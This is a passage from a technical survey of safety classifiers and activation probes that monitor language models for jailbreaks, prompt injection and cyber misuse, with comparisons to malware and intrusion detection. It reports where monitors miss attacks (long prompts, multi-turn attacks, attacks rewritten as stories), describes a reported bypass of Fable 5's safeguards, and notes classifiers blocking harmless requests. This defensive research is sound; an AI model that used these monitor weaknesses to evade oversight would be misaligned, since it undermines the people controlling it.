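*When Benchmarks Lie* includes a Mahalanobis baseline in its leave-one-dataset-out test, where both the attacks and the harmless prompts come from new sources. The baseline uses Llama-3.1-8B's activations to compute a prompt's distance to the average attack and to the average harmless prompt, then turns the two distances into class probabilities. Unlike AdaptiveGuard, it never rejects a prompt for being far from both averages, so the test measures how well classifying by distance generalises but not whether distance can be used to detect unfamiliar prompts.

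Its overall accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for Fomin's trained linear probe on the same activations. Individual datasets varied far more.

| Dataset held out | Contents | Distance baseline | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Emails, code and tables, 95% with injections | 32.0% | 63.1% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 34.0% | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 36.5% | 55.8% |
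| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 92.7% | 82.6% |

The distance baseline was more accurate than the probe on all five harmless datasets. Across them, it flagged about 3% of harmless prompts and the probe about 7%, so some of the probe's advantage on attacks comes from flagging more prompts overall. But most of the gap on indirect injection remains when the false positive rates are equal. On BIPIA and LLMail combined, the distance baseline caught between 31% and 34% of the injections. At a false positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60%.

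Fomin concludes that detecting instructions embedded in other material requires a learned boundary, not just distance to a class average. One likely reason is that a single planted sentence barely changes an email's activations. Another is that one average poorly summarizes a class that includes plain harmful requests, role-play and injected emails. The average of several separate clusters can be far from all of them, and an injected email may be closer to the harmless average than to this one.

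These results are much worse than AdaptiveGuard's, but the two tests measure different abilities. AdaptiveGuard had to detect that Base64 or a long template was unlike a short English question. Fomin's baseline had to sort emails into two varied classes, using features not trained for the task. A rejection rule might flag more of the injected emails, but if it reacted mainly to the email format, it would also flag harmless ones.

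### Signals across layers

Several papers from 2026 use changes in a model's activations from layer to layer to detect jailbreaks. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a score that requires no training. At each chosen layer, it converts the activations into a prediction of the next token and measures the prediction's entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. The detector uses the pattern of entropy over the whole prompt and aims to recognise attempted jailbreaks, whether or not they would succeed.

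*TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the Mahalanobis distance between the model's activations at selected layers and those of harmless prompts, token by token as the model writes its answer. Like an output classifier, it might catch a disguised request once the model starts to comply.

A third method changes the model's computation as well as examining it. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) finds layers where jailbreaks and harmless prompts differ, and bypasses selected layers while the model answers. In a test on 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts, it stopped 78 jailbreaks and left 94 harmless answers intact. Broken or repetitive text counted as a successful defence, so some of the 78 may have produced nonsense instead of a refusal. The prompts were new to the method, but the attack techniques may not have been.

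The most detailed results come from Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. Their detector, HERALD, learns a direction at each layer that separates harmful prompts from safe ones:

v ∝ S⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe)

Here μ_harm and μ_safe are the average activations of the two groups, and S measures the variation within them. If both groups have the same covariance, comparing a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the two averages is equivalent to measuring its position along this direction.

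HERALD measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the harmful direction at every layer. For harmful prompts, this alignment usually rises steadily through the network, while for harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. HERALD summarises this curve in seven numbers, including the final alignment, how consistently it rises and the layer where it first becomes high. A separate network with 288 parameters then uses these numbers to classify the prompt.

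Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix and tested it on that dataset and seven others. With activations from the language model OLMo2-7B, its F1 on the jailbreak benchmark WildJailbreak was 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best of four unnamed guardrails. The final layer alone gave an F1 of 96.3, so most of this performance didn't depend on the shape of the curve. They also write that HERALD beat every guardrail on this benchmark with all four language models they tried, but in their own results it scored between 92.1 and 95.8 with the other three models, below the two best guardrails.

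Methods that use covariance must estimate the variation within each group, which is hard because activations have thousands of dimensions. Mohammad and Bayazıt used shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a much simpler one. Without shrinkage, HERALD's F1 with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.3 to 61.3. A Mahalanobis detector that works directly on a large model's activations faces the same problem, so a poor result may come from a bad covariance estimate rather than from using distance.

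Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on labelled harmful prompts and didn't deliberately hold out any type of attack. WildJailbreak comes from the same research institute as WildGuardMix, so its jailbreaks may resemble those in the training data. HERALD did worse than the best guardrail on two datasets of toxic or policy-violating text, by 4.3 and 8.4 points. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that harm in these datasets is often implicit, and that the training data may contain too little similar text. They could test whether the rising pattern also appears in new attacks by removing a whole family of techniques from WildGuardMix, learning the directions again and measuring how many of the removed attacks HERALD catches.

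## Monitors in live use: changing traffic and false alarms

The tests described so far use a fixed set of labeled prompts, and the researcher chooses what share are attacks. In live use, harmless traffic keeps changing as people find new uses for a system. Attacks are usually rare, and an attack that gets past the monitor is normally not recorded as one.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives two reasons why a classifier can perform poorly after release. It was trained on a policy that may differ from the operator's, and traffic drifts as usage changes and attackers adapt. The paper measures performance by adherence, the share of traffic on which the classifier's verdict matches the operator's policy. Its method estimates whether each verdict is correct, then uses these estimates both to correct verdicts and to detect drift without new labels. But adherence can be high even when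 the classifier misses every attack. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, a classifier that lets every prompt through has an adherence of 99.99%.

### Probes for cyber misuse of Gemini

Kramár and colleagues prepared activation probes for live use at Google to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because security professionals ask for many of the same things as attackers, and ordinary programming questions can look similar too.

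The experiment varied the harmless traffic as well as the attacks. The harmless training prompts came from one Google product and the harmless test prompts from another. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on harmless prompts unrelated to programming, then tested on programming prompts.

Nearly all the training examples were short, while the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each long prompt contained several codebases and one request, either an ordinary programming question or an attack. The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 50-token request in such a prompt gets about 0.006% of the weight. That probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most, still missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts.

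Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the team had to build a system to move data in and out. They therefore looked for ways to handle long prompts while training only on short ones.

One remedy was to change how the probe combines its scores. A probe can take the highest token score instead of an average, so that harmless text can't dilute an attack. But every harmless token is then another chance for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 59% of the time. One probe of this kind flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82.1% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise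 for further tests, a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest.

The second remedy was automated search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The table compares the main results, with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash in the last column.

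| Test prompts | Average | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Ten-token windows | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | | |
| Short programming prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
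| Long programming prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |

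Both new designs largely solved the problem of long prompts. AlphaEvolve's result is slightly weaker evidence of generalisation, because the search scored designs on some long prompts, though the probes never trained on them. Neither design helped much with attacks spread over several turns, and the window probe was no better than the attention probe on attacks rewritten as stories.

The window probe missed only 2.4% of jailbreaks, even though its training data contained none. These jailbreaks were short attacks disguised with wrappers, and the probe missed 8.6% of short attacks without wrappers. It may therefore have been reacting partly to the wrappers. The test included no harmless requests in the same wrappers, so it can't show how often the probe would flag those.

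For the other two remedies, the paper reports only an overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. One remedy was to train each probe from 100 random starting points and keep the version that performed best on separate validation data. This lowered the error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for switching from the averaging probe to the best design.

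The last remedy was a cascade that sends prompts with mid-range probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't say which design or threshold Google adopted, what happens after a flag, or how many flags the probes raise on live traffic. Their error rates come from test sets, and they give no evidence for their claim that the deployment was successful.

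Their choice of threshold also traded false alarms against missed attacks. They first gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they later settled on. With that setting, the window probe flagged 0.2% of short programming prompts, compared with 0.7% under the final weights, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks and 69.6% of those rewritten as stories. They decided that this was too many misses and increased the weight. Even a false positive rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms in every million harmless prompts.

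### When attacks are rare

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a share π of prompts are attacks, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

AdaptiveGuard, the distance detector that Yang and colleagues tested, caught 95.5% of attacks with a precision of 96.8% and a false positive rate of about 3.5%. But more than half of the test prompts were disguised attacks, and precision falls when attacks are rarer. If a live system received a million prompts, of which 100 were attacks, the detector would catch about 95 of them at the same rates. It would also flag 3.5% of the other 999,900 prompts, or about 35,000. Its precision would then be about 0.3%, or roughly one correct flag in 370.

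| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 95 | 35,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, about half the flags would be correct. The table keeps the catch rate constant, but raising the threshold on a real detector would normally lower the catch rate. If the detector caught only half of the attacks at that setting, precision would be 33% and it would miss 50 attacks.

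The share of prompts that are attacks is also a guess. If it were one in 100 rather than one in 10,000, about 22% of alerts would be real attacks at the original false-positive rate of 3.5%. A small service that attackers have targeted could therefore get useful alerts from a detector that would raise too many false alarms on a large public chatbot.

The calculation assumes that live harmless traffic resembles the ordinary prompts in the test, which is doubtful. The test left out unusual harmless prompts, and only 314 of its 954 ordinary prompts were harmless. The false positive rate on harmless prompts could have been anywhere from zero to 10.5%, depending on how many of the roughly 33 false alarms came from those 314.

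A test of this size also can't confirm a false alarm rate as low as 0.01%. To do so with 95% confidence, an operator would need to run about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

A Cisco blog post about a tool for setting thresholds recommends choosing them by false positive rate, because the chance that a flag is correct depends on the distribution of attacks, which are rare. Developers can do this before release, since it requires only the scores of harmless prompts. The threshold is reliable only while harmless traffic stays similar. If an operator had set one on short prompts for Kramár and colleagues' highest-token probe, false alarms would have become a serious problem once users began uploading whole codebases.

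### What can follow a flag

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what the system does with them.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit of a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request or send it to a weaker model | A user loses the answer or gets a worse one | Stops the attack immediately |
| Ask a second, costlier classifier | Some delay and computation | Stops the attack if the second classifier agrees |
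| Send it to a human reviewer | The reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy | Often too late for that answer, but can end the attacker's access |
| Log it for later training | Little, unless someone labels it wrongly | No immediate protection, but may help catch the next one |

Developers often combine these. On most Anthropic products, cybersecurity requests blocked on Fable 5.1 go to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 pauses its answer when a classifier on its activations detects likely harm, and a separate check decides whether to continue. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard says the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower reasoning classifier will check. Sometimes the slower check runs while the user is reading the answer, and OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds a problem.

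A flag can also affect more than the request that triggered it. OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and that it may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

A second classifier can greatly reduce the number of alarms. In the example above, it would read about 35,000 flagged prompts instead of the full million. Suppose it performs like Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 91.4% of short attacks and flagged 0.3% of short programming prompts in Kramár and colleagues' test. The last column assumes that a person spends two minutes on each remaining flag.

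| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 95 | 35,000 | 0.3% | 1,170 hours |
| Second stage flags 0.3% of the harmless prompts it receives | 87 | 105 | 45% | 6 hours |
| Second stage flags 14.1% of them | 87 | 4,930 | 1.7% | 167 hours |

The middle row is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. The harmless prompts that the first classifier sends to the second are the ones that look most like attacks. The last row uses a rate of 14.1%, the share of harmless security questions that Flash flagged. An operator should measure the second classifier's errors on prompts that the first has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

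The second stage also misses some attacks, perhaps most often when they are new. If LlamaGuard, which caught only 12% of Base64 requests, were the second stage behind AdaptiveGuard, it would probably clear most of the Base64 attacks that AdaptiveGuard had correctly flagged as unfamiliar. A first stage that is allowed many false alarms, such as the one in Cunningham and colleagues' system, helps against new attacks only if the next stage can recognise them.

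A reasoning model used as the second stage can also fail to give an answer. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, limited how many tokens OpenAI's o3 could use to judge a prompt. o3 returned a valid score for half of the harmless prompts with a limit of 46 tokens, but needed a limit of 117 to score half of the adversarial ones. With a limit between the two, the monitor would fail to score most attacks while still scoring most harmless prompts. The adversarial prompts may have needed more tokens because of their length or added suffixes rather than their harmfulness. Either way, an operator shouldn't treat a missing score as a pass.

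### Detecting drift and missed attacks

An operator can watch for changes in traffic by comparing a classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. Leong tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of earlier prompts scored below 0.2 and 70% of the latest 100 did, the gap at that score is 0.20. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a threshold.

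Across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts while raising no alarm on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100, it raised the alarm after about 40 steps on average. But on varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. Much like the classifier it monitors, the drift monitor is therefore less reliable on traffic that differs from the data used to set it up.

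A drift monitor is also unlikely to detect a rare new attack. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, only about 1% of windows of 100 prompts contain one. A single attack can change the monitor's statistic by at most 0.01, far less than its normal variation. The monitor would be more useful once many people are sending copies of an attack, provided the copies get unusual scores.

Reviewing flags doesn't reveal missed attacks either. A reviewer can estimate precision from a sample of flagged prompts, but estimating the catch rate also requires finding attacks among the prompts that the monitor passed. In the AdaptiveGuard example, only four or five of the roughly 965,000 unflagged prompts are attacks, so a reviewer would have to read more than 200,000 prompts, on average, to find one. Even if the monitor missed half of the attacks, the reviewer would have to read about 19,000.

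For this reason, operators often learn of a miss from outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days of its release in June 2026. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same.

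The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This is evidence that a developer can quickly fix a known weakness, but not that the classifier generalises to new techniques. Anthropic also says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

### What developers have published

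According to Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This flag rate includes correct blocks, so it is not a false positive rate. A session can contain many requests, so the safeguards could block a much smaller share of requests.

The rate for a particular group of users could be much higher. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it kept handing their requests to a weaker one. On ProgramBench, the hand-over rate was 100%. An anonymous tester, seconds0, found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions. That test was small and covered only one point in time, and exam questions aren't typical traffic. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's average, but they show that it is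 a poor estimate of the rate for people whose work is close to a restricted subject.

Most of Anthropic's later figures are reductions, such as the 85% cut in biology hand-overs. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive threshold.

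A similar problem affects a figure for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Kelly, writing for the AI company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as telling users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which would be true only if correct interventions fell by the same proportion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has better evidence on false alarms, because the company measured them on real traffic. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier. The safeguards then use both the probe's and the classifier's verdicts to determine whether to block it. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these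 than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did.

This comparison uses the same sessions for every model, so a change in traffic can't explain the difference. But the sessions came from users of other models, and users of Fable 5.1 may ask for different things. The labels also depend on the grading model's judgement.

The system card's evidence on misses is weaker. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on a test of harmful examples, but those examples came from categories Anthropic had already defined. For a separate test on finding software vulnerabilities, the company drew its examples from traffic its monitoring probes had selected, so the sample can't show what those probes miss.

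Many of the safety measurements OpenAI publishes concern the model rather than the monitors around it. The system card for GPT-5.6 reports error rates on difficult cases, with the system-level safeguards turned off, and warns that these rates don't represent average traffic. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a pilot closer to live conditions. OpenAI used conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, with identifying details removed, to estimate how often the new model would behave in ways relevant to safety. The same method could estimate a monitor's flag rate before release, though someone would still have to label the flagged conversations.

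OpenAI's public statements are less specific about the monitors themselves. The *Cybersecurity checks* page says the company expects the safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but gives no number. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says the model is better than its predecessor at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but this refers to the model's own answers. A classifier could still block a harmless request that the model would have answered.

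## Time-ordered evidence from malware and intrusion detection

Developers of antivirus software and network intrusion detectors have used machine learning for decades, while attackers have kept producing new families of malware and new ways into networks. Researchers in these fields have large collections of dated attacks, which safety classifier researchers mostly lack, so they can train a classifier on everything known up to a certain date and test it on what came later. Some of the later attacks were new at the time, unlike those in a hold-out experiment.

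### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of promising research. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding activity similar to what it has seen than at finding new kinds of activity. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic. The detector therefore works only if its training data covers nearly all kinds of normal traffic.

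They gave several reasons why this is especially hard in networks. Errors do more harm than in a task like recommending books, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Normal traffic also varies enormously, even within one network and from one hour to the next. And unusual traffic isn't necessarily malicious. A huge file transfer at night might be a theft or a new backup system, and the traffic alone may not show which.

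Recent results support them. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four classifiers on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard dataset of five days of network traffic. Two of the classifiers, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. Zaro held out each of six attack families in turn and set every threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

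| Family held out | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding from many machines (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flooding from one machine (DoS) | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Port scanning | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Botnet | 94% | 21% | 29% | 18% |
| Web attacks | 59% | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| Average | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |

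All four classifiers caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they were trained on. They also caught DDoS attacks when that family was left out of training, probably because DDoS resembles the DoS attacks that remained. But the resemblance didn't help the neural networks catch DoS attacks when DoS was left out and DDoS remained. The botnet and web attack rows are based on few examples.

Results also varied widely with the training sample. Zaro ran each experiment five times with different samples, and the random forest caught 81–85% of port scans in two runs but only 23–26% in the other three. A single hold-out run can therefore be very misleading.

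Two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic did worse. An autoencoder caught 4.6% of attacks on average, and an isolation forest, which looks for inputs that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 10.5%. Their AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.88. Most attacks looked stranger than most harmless traffic, but not stranger than the oddest 1% of it. Sommer and Paxson described this problem of variety in network traffic. Rejecting inputs with low softmax confidence didn't solve the problem either. When the classifiers were trained to name the attack family, this method raised XGBoost's average to 53% but lowered the random forest's from 76% to 67%.

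*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a worse failure on the same dataset. With two families held out, its classifiers caught none of 159 attacks, yet their weighted F1 stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless.

### Random splits and time-ordered splits

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much the usual way of testing malware classifiers exaggerates their performance. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and used them to test two well-known classifiers, which they scored by F1. Drebin checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls system functions.

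| How they divided the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Take malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A random split usually puts at least one member of every malware family in the training data, and one variant can be enough for a classifier to recognise the others. The third row has a different flaw: if the malware is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can separate them by signs of age, such as the use of newer system functions. Safety classifiers can take a similar shortcut by recognising the dataset a prompt came from.

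A time-ordered test also needs a realistic share of attacks. When 90% of both the training and test apps were malware, the time-ordered F1 was 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid, so the classifiers' performance hardly seemed to decline over time. But flagging every app as malware would have given an F1 of 0.95.

The realistic scores still don't measure how many new families the classifiers caught. The apps from 2015 and 2016 include old families as well as new ones, and F1 also falls when changes in harmless apps cause false alarms. Regular retraining helps, but an extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

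### Conformal rejection in Transcend and Transcendent

Researchers call these changes in the data concept drift. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed a way to notice it before a malware classifier starts making many mistakes, and tested it on Android and Windows malware. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, explained the theory behind it and built a faster version called Transcendent. The method, conformal evaluation, works as follows:

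1. Train the classifier on part of the labelled data and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, which is higher for inputs that fit their class less well. For Drebin, an app's score is higher the closer it lies to the boundary between malware and harmless apps.
3. When a new input arrives, let the classifier label it. Then compute its p-value, the share of calibration examples with that label whose nonconformity scores are at least as high.
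4. Reject the input if its p-value is below the threshold for that label.

Suppose the cookery assistant's classifier labels the biscuit email "safe", and the calibration data include 200 safe prompts. If only 6 of them are at least as close to the boundary as the email, the email's p-value is 6/200, or 0.03, and the system rejects it because 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.05. If the email were further inside the "safe" region and 120 of the 200 were at least as close to the boundary, its p-value would be 0.60 and the system would accept it.

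The second case is a serious weakness for detecting new attacks. An input deep inside the wrong region looks ordinary when scored by its distance to the boundary, as with Scheirer and colleagues' raccoon. Conformal evaluation also lacks the guarantees of conformal prediction, the theory it comes from. Those guarantees depend on new inputs coming from the same source as the old ones, and conformal evaluation uses a low p-value as a sign that they don't.

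Barbero and colleagues trained and calibrated Drebin on apps from 2014, then tested it on the next four years without retraining. The full dataset had 232,848 harmless apps and 26,387 malicious ones. They chose thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of apps in calibration. The table shows F1 averaged over the 48 test months.

| Calibration method | No rejection | Accepted apps, using p-values | Accepted apps, using the classifier's probabilities |
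|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ten sets, with a majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Rejecting apps by p-value greatly improved the decisions on the apps that were kept, but rejecting them by probability barely helped. This is a little puzzling because, with one calibration set and one linear classifier, the p-value ranks the apps under each label by their distance from the boundary, and a probability computed from that distance should rank them the same way. Much of the p-value's advantage may therefore come from where the thresholds fell.

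The share of rejected apps started near the 15% target and rose every year. Rejections averaged about 26 apps a day. Barbero and colleagues estimate that 15% is about 20 apps a day, which would make the average rejection rate roughly 20%. They also cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day.

An F1 of 0.95 on accepted apps leaves out rejected malware, which someone still has to examine, so it doesn't show that the system identified nearly all malware. Barbero and colleagues also write that, for two of their three calibration methods, every rejected app would have been misclassified, because F1 on the rejected apps was zero. But F1 ignores harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes, so a score of zero shows only that the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware. Some of the rejected apps could have been harmless ones it would have labelled correctly.

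They also found a flaw in the original Transcend test, which simulated drift by training on one malware dataset and testing on another. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the training and test malware differed by 697, compared with an average of 190 in their own dated data. The original test therefore made drift easier to detect than it normally is.

### CADE and contrastive distance

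Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, argued that methods like Transcend depend too much on a good measure of distance, and trained a network to learn one. CADE is an autoencoder that, besides rebuilding its input, trains on pairs of examples. If d is the distance between two compressed examples, the extra loss is d² when they belong to the same class and

max(0, m − d)²

when they belong to different classes, where m is a fixed margin. Training therefore pulls each class into a tight cluster and pushes different classes apart.

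To decide whether an input is new, CADE measures its distance from the centre of each class and compares it with the distances typical of that class:

A = |distance − median distance| / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much distances within a class usually vary. CADE flags an input if A exceeds 3.5 for every class. Suppose prompts about cake have a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, while prompts about bread have a median of 1.5 and a MAD of 0.5. A biscuit request at a distance of 2.0 from the cake centre and 2.5 from the bread centre has A values of 5 for cake and 2 for bread. The bread value is below 3.5, so CADE accepts the request as a plausible bread prompt.

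The Android test used 3,317 malware samples from eight families. The researchers held out each family in turn and split the rest by date. CADE's average F1 for detecting the unseen family was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend. On network traffic with three attack families and one harmless class, CADE scored 0.96 and Transcend 0.65. In a trial with a security company, CADE was trained on 10 families of Windows malware and had an F1 of 0.95 on a test set with 160 unseen families.

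CADE's Android test contained no harmless apps, so it measured only whether CADE could tell new malware from known malware. That is useful for sorting samples that an analyst already knows are malicious. The unseen family also made up between 17% and 66% of the test samples, so precision would be much lower if new attacks were rare. CADE also had trouble when known families changed. With one family held out, it flagged many samples from two others because their later variants looked unlike the few early ones in training.

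### Whether the gains held up

*Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) repeated CADE's Android test on the same eight families, and CADE's average F1 was only 0.62. If the unseen family is the positive class, flagging every sample would have given about 0.53. The paper's own method, which also learns distances from labelled examples, scored 0.78 or 0.81 depending on how it identified outliers. CADE's original score of 0.96 may be higher partly because Yang and colleagues ranked the samples and simulated an analyst working down the list, which is an easier test than a fixed alarm threshold.

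Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) ran a larger and more realistic comparison in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained ten classifiers and four versions of Transcendent on the first year of data, then updated each with 400 newly labelled apps a month. They also used a separate rejection rule, with a target of setting aside 400 apps a month, or about 12% of arrivals.

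CADE's central assumption failed in this test because its mistakes were concentrated among apps at ordinary distances from the class centres. Rejecting the most distant apps therefore removed few errors. However, the classifier had only two classes, malware and harmless, whereas CADE was designed mainly for data with many families. Most safety classifiers also have two classes, so the newer result is more relevant to them.

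Rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps for most classifiers but raised it for all four versions of Transcendent at every monthly budget tested. Cavallaro also co-wrote the Transcend and Transcendent papers, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful. Every method's F1 declined over the 30 test months, even with monthly updates. The decline was mild or absent on three older datasets, so how fast performance declines depends heavily on the data.

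Newer methods learn when to reject a sample instead of adding a rejection rule after training. *DRMD* (2025) trains one model to classify and reject samples jointly. It reports an average gain of 14.5 points over its baselines when rejection is allowed, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points across settings. Without rejection or retraining, its time-averaged F1 was only 0.44 to 0.61.

### How much carries over to language-model monitors

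Malware detectors and safety classifiers both face rare attacks, changing traffic and new attack families that may not resemble old ones. The malware results are good evidence that random splits overstate performance on future attacks, but weaker evidence of how much performance a safety classifier will lose.

One reason is that the classifiers start with very different information. Drebin represents an app as a fixed list of components, and a component that first appears after training isn't on the list. A safety classifier built on a language model takes ordinary text as input, and the language model's training may already have covered the dangers of a new request's subject, so the classifier could generalise better than the malware results suggest. But jailbreak techniques may change faster than malware techniques, because a new jailbreak needs only new text, while new malware has to be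 a working program.

Labels are also harder to settle for prompts than for apps. Analysts can run a suspicious app, and researchers usually label apps by how many antivirus products flag them. Context matters for apps too. Barbero and colleagues note that a request to read a phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. The label for a dual-use question, though, may depend on the user's intent, which the text doesn't reveal.

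Rejection is also less practical for a chatbot, because its users expect an answer within seconds, whereas an app store can hold back 26 apps a day until someone checks them.

Dated examples of attacks on language models are scarce. Pendlebury and colleagues drew their sample from a public archive of more than 8.5 million Android apps, most with antivirus results. No comparable public archive of attacks on language models exists, partly because providers can't freely share their users' conversations.

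### A time-ordered test on jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dated dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data and tested it on the following nine. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

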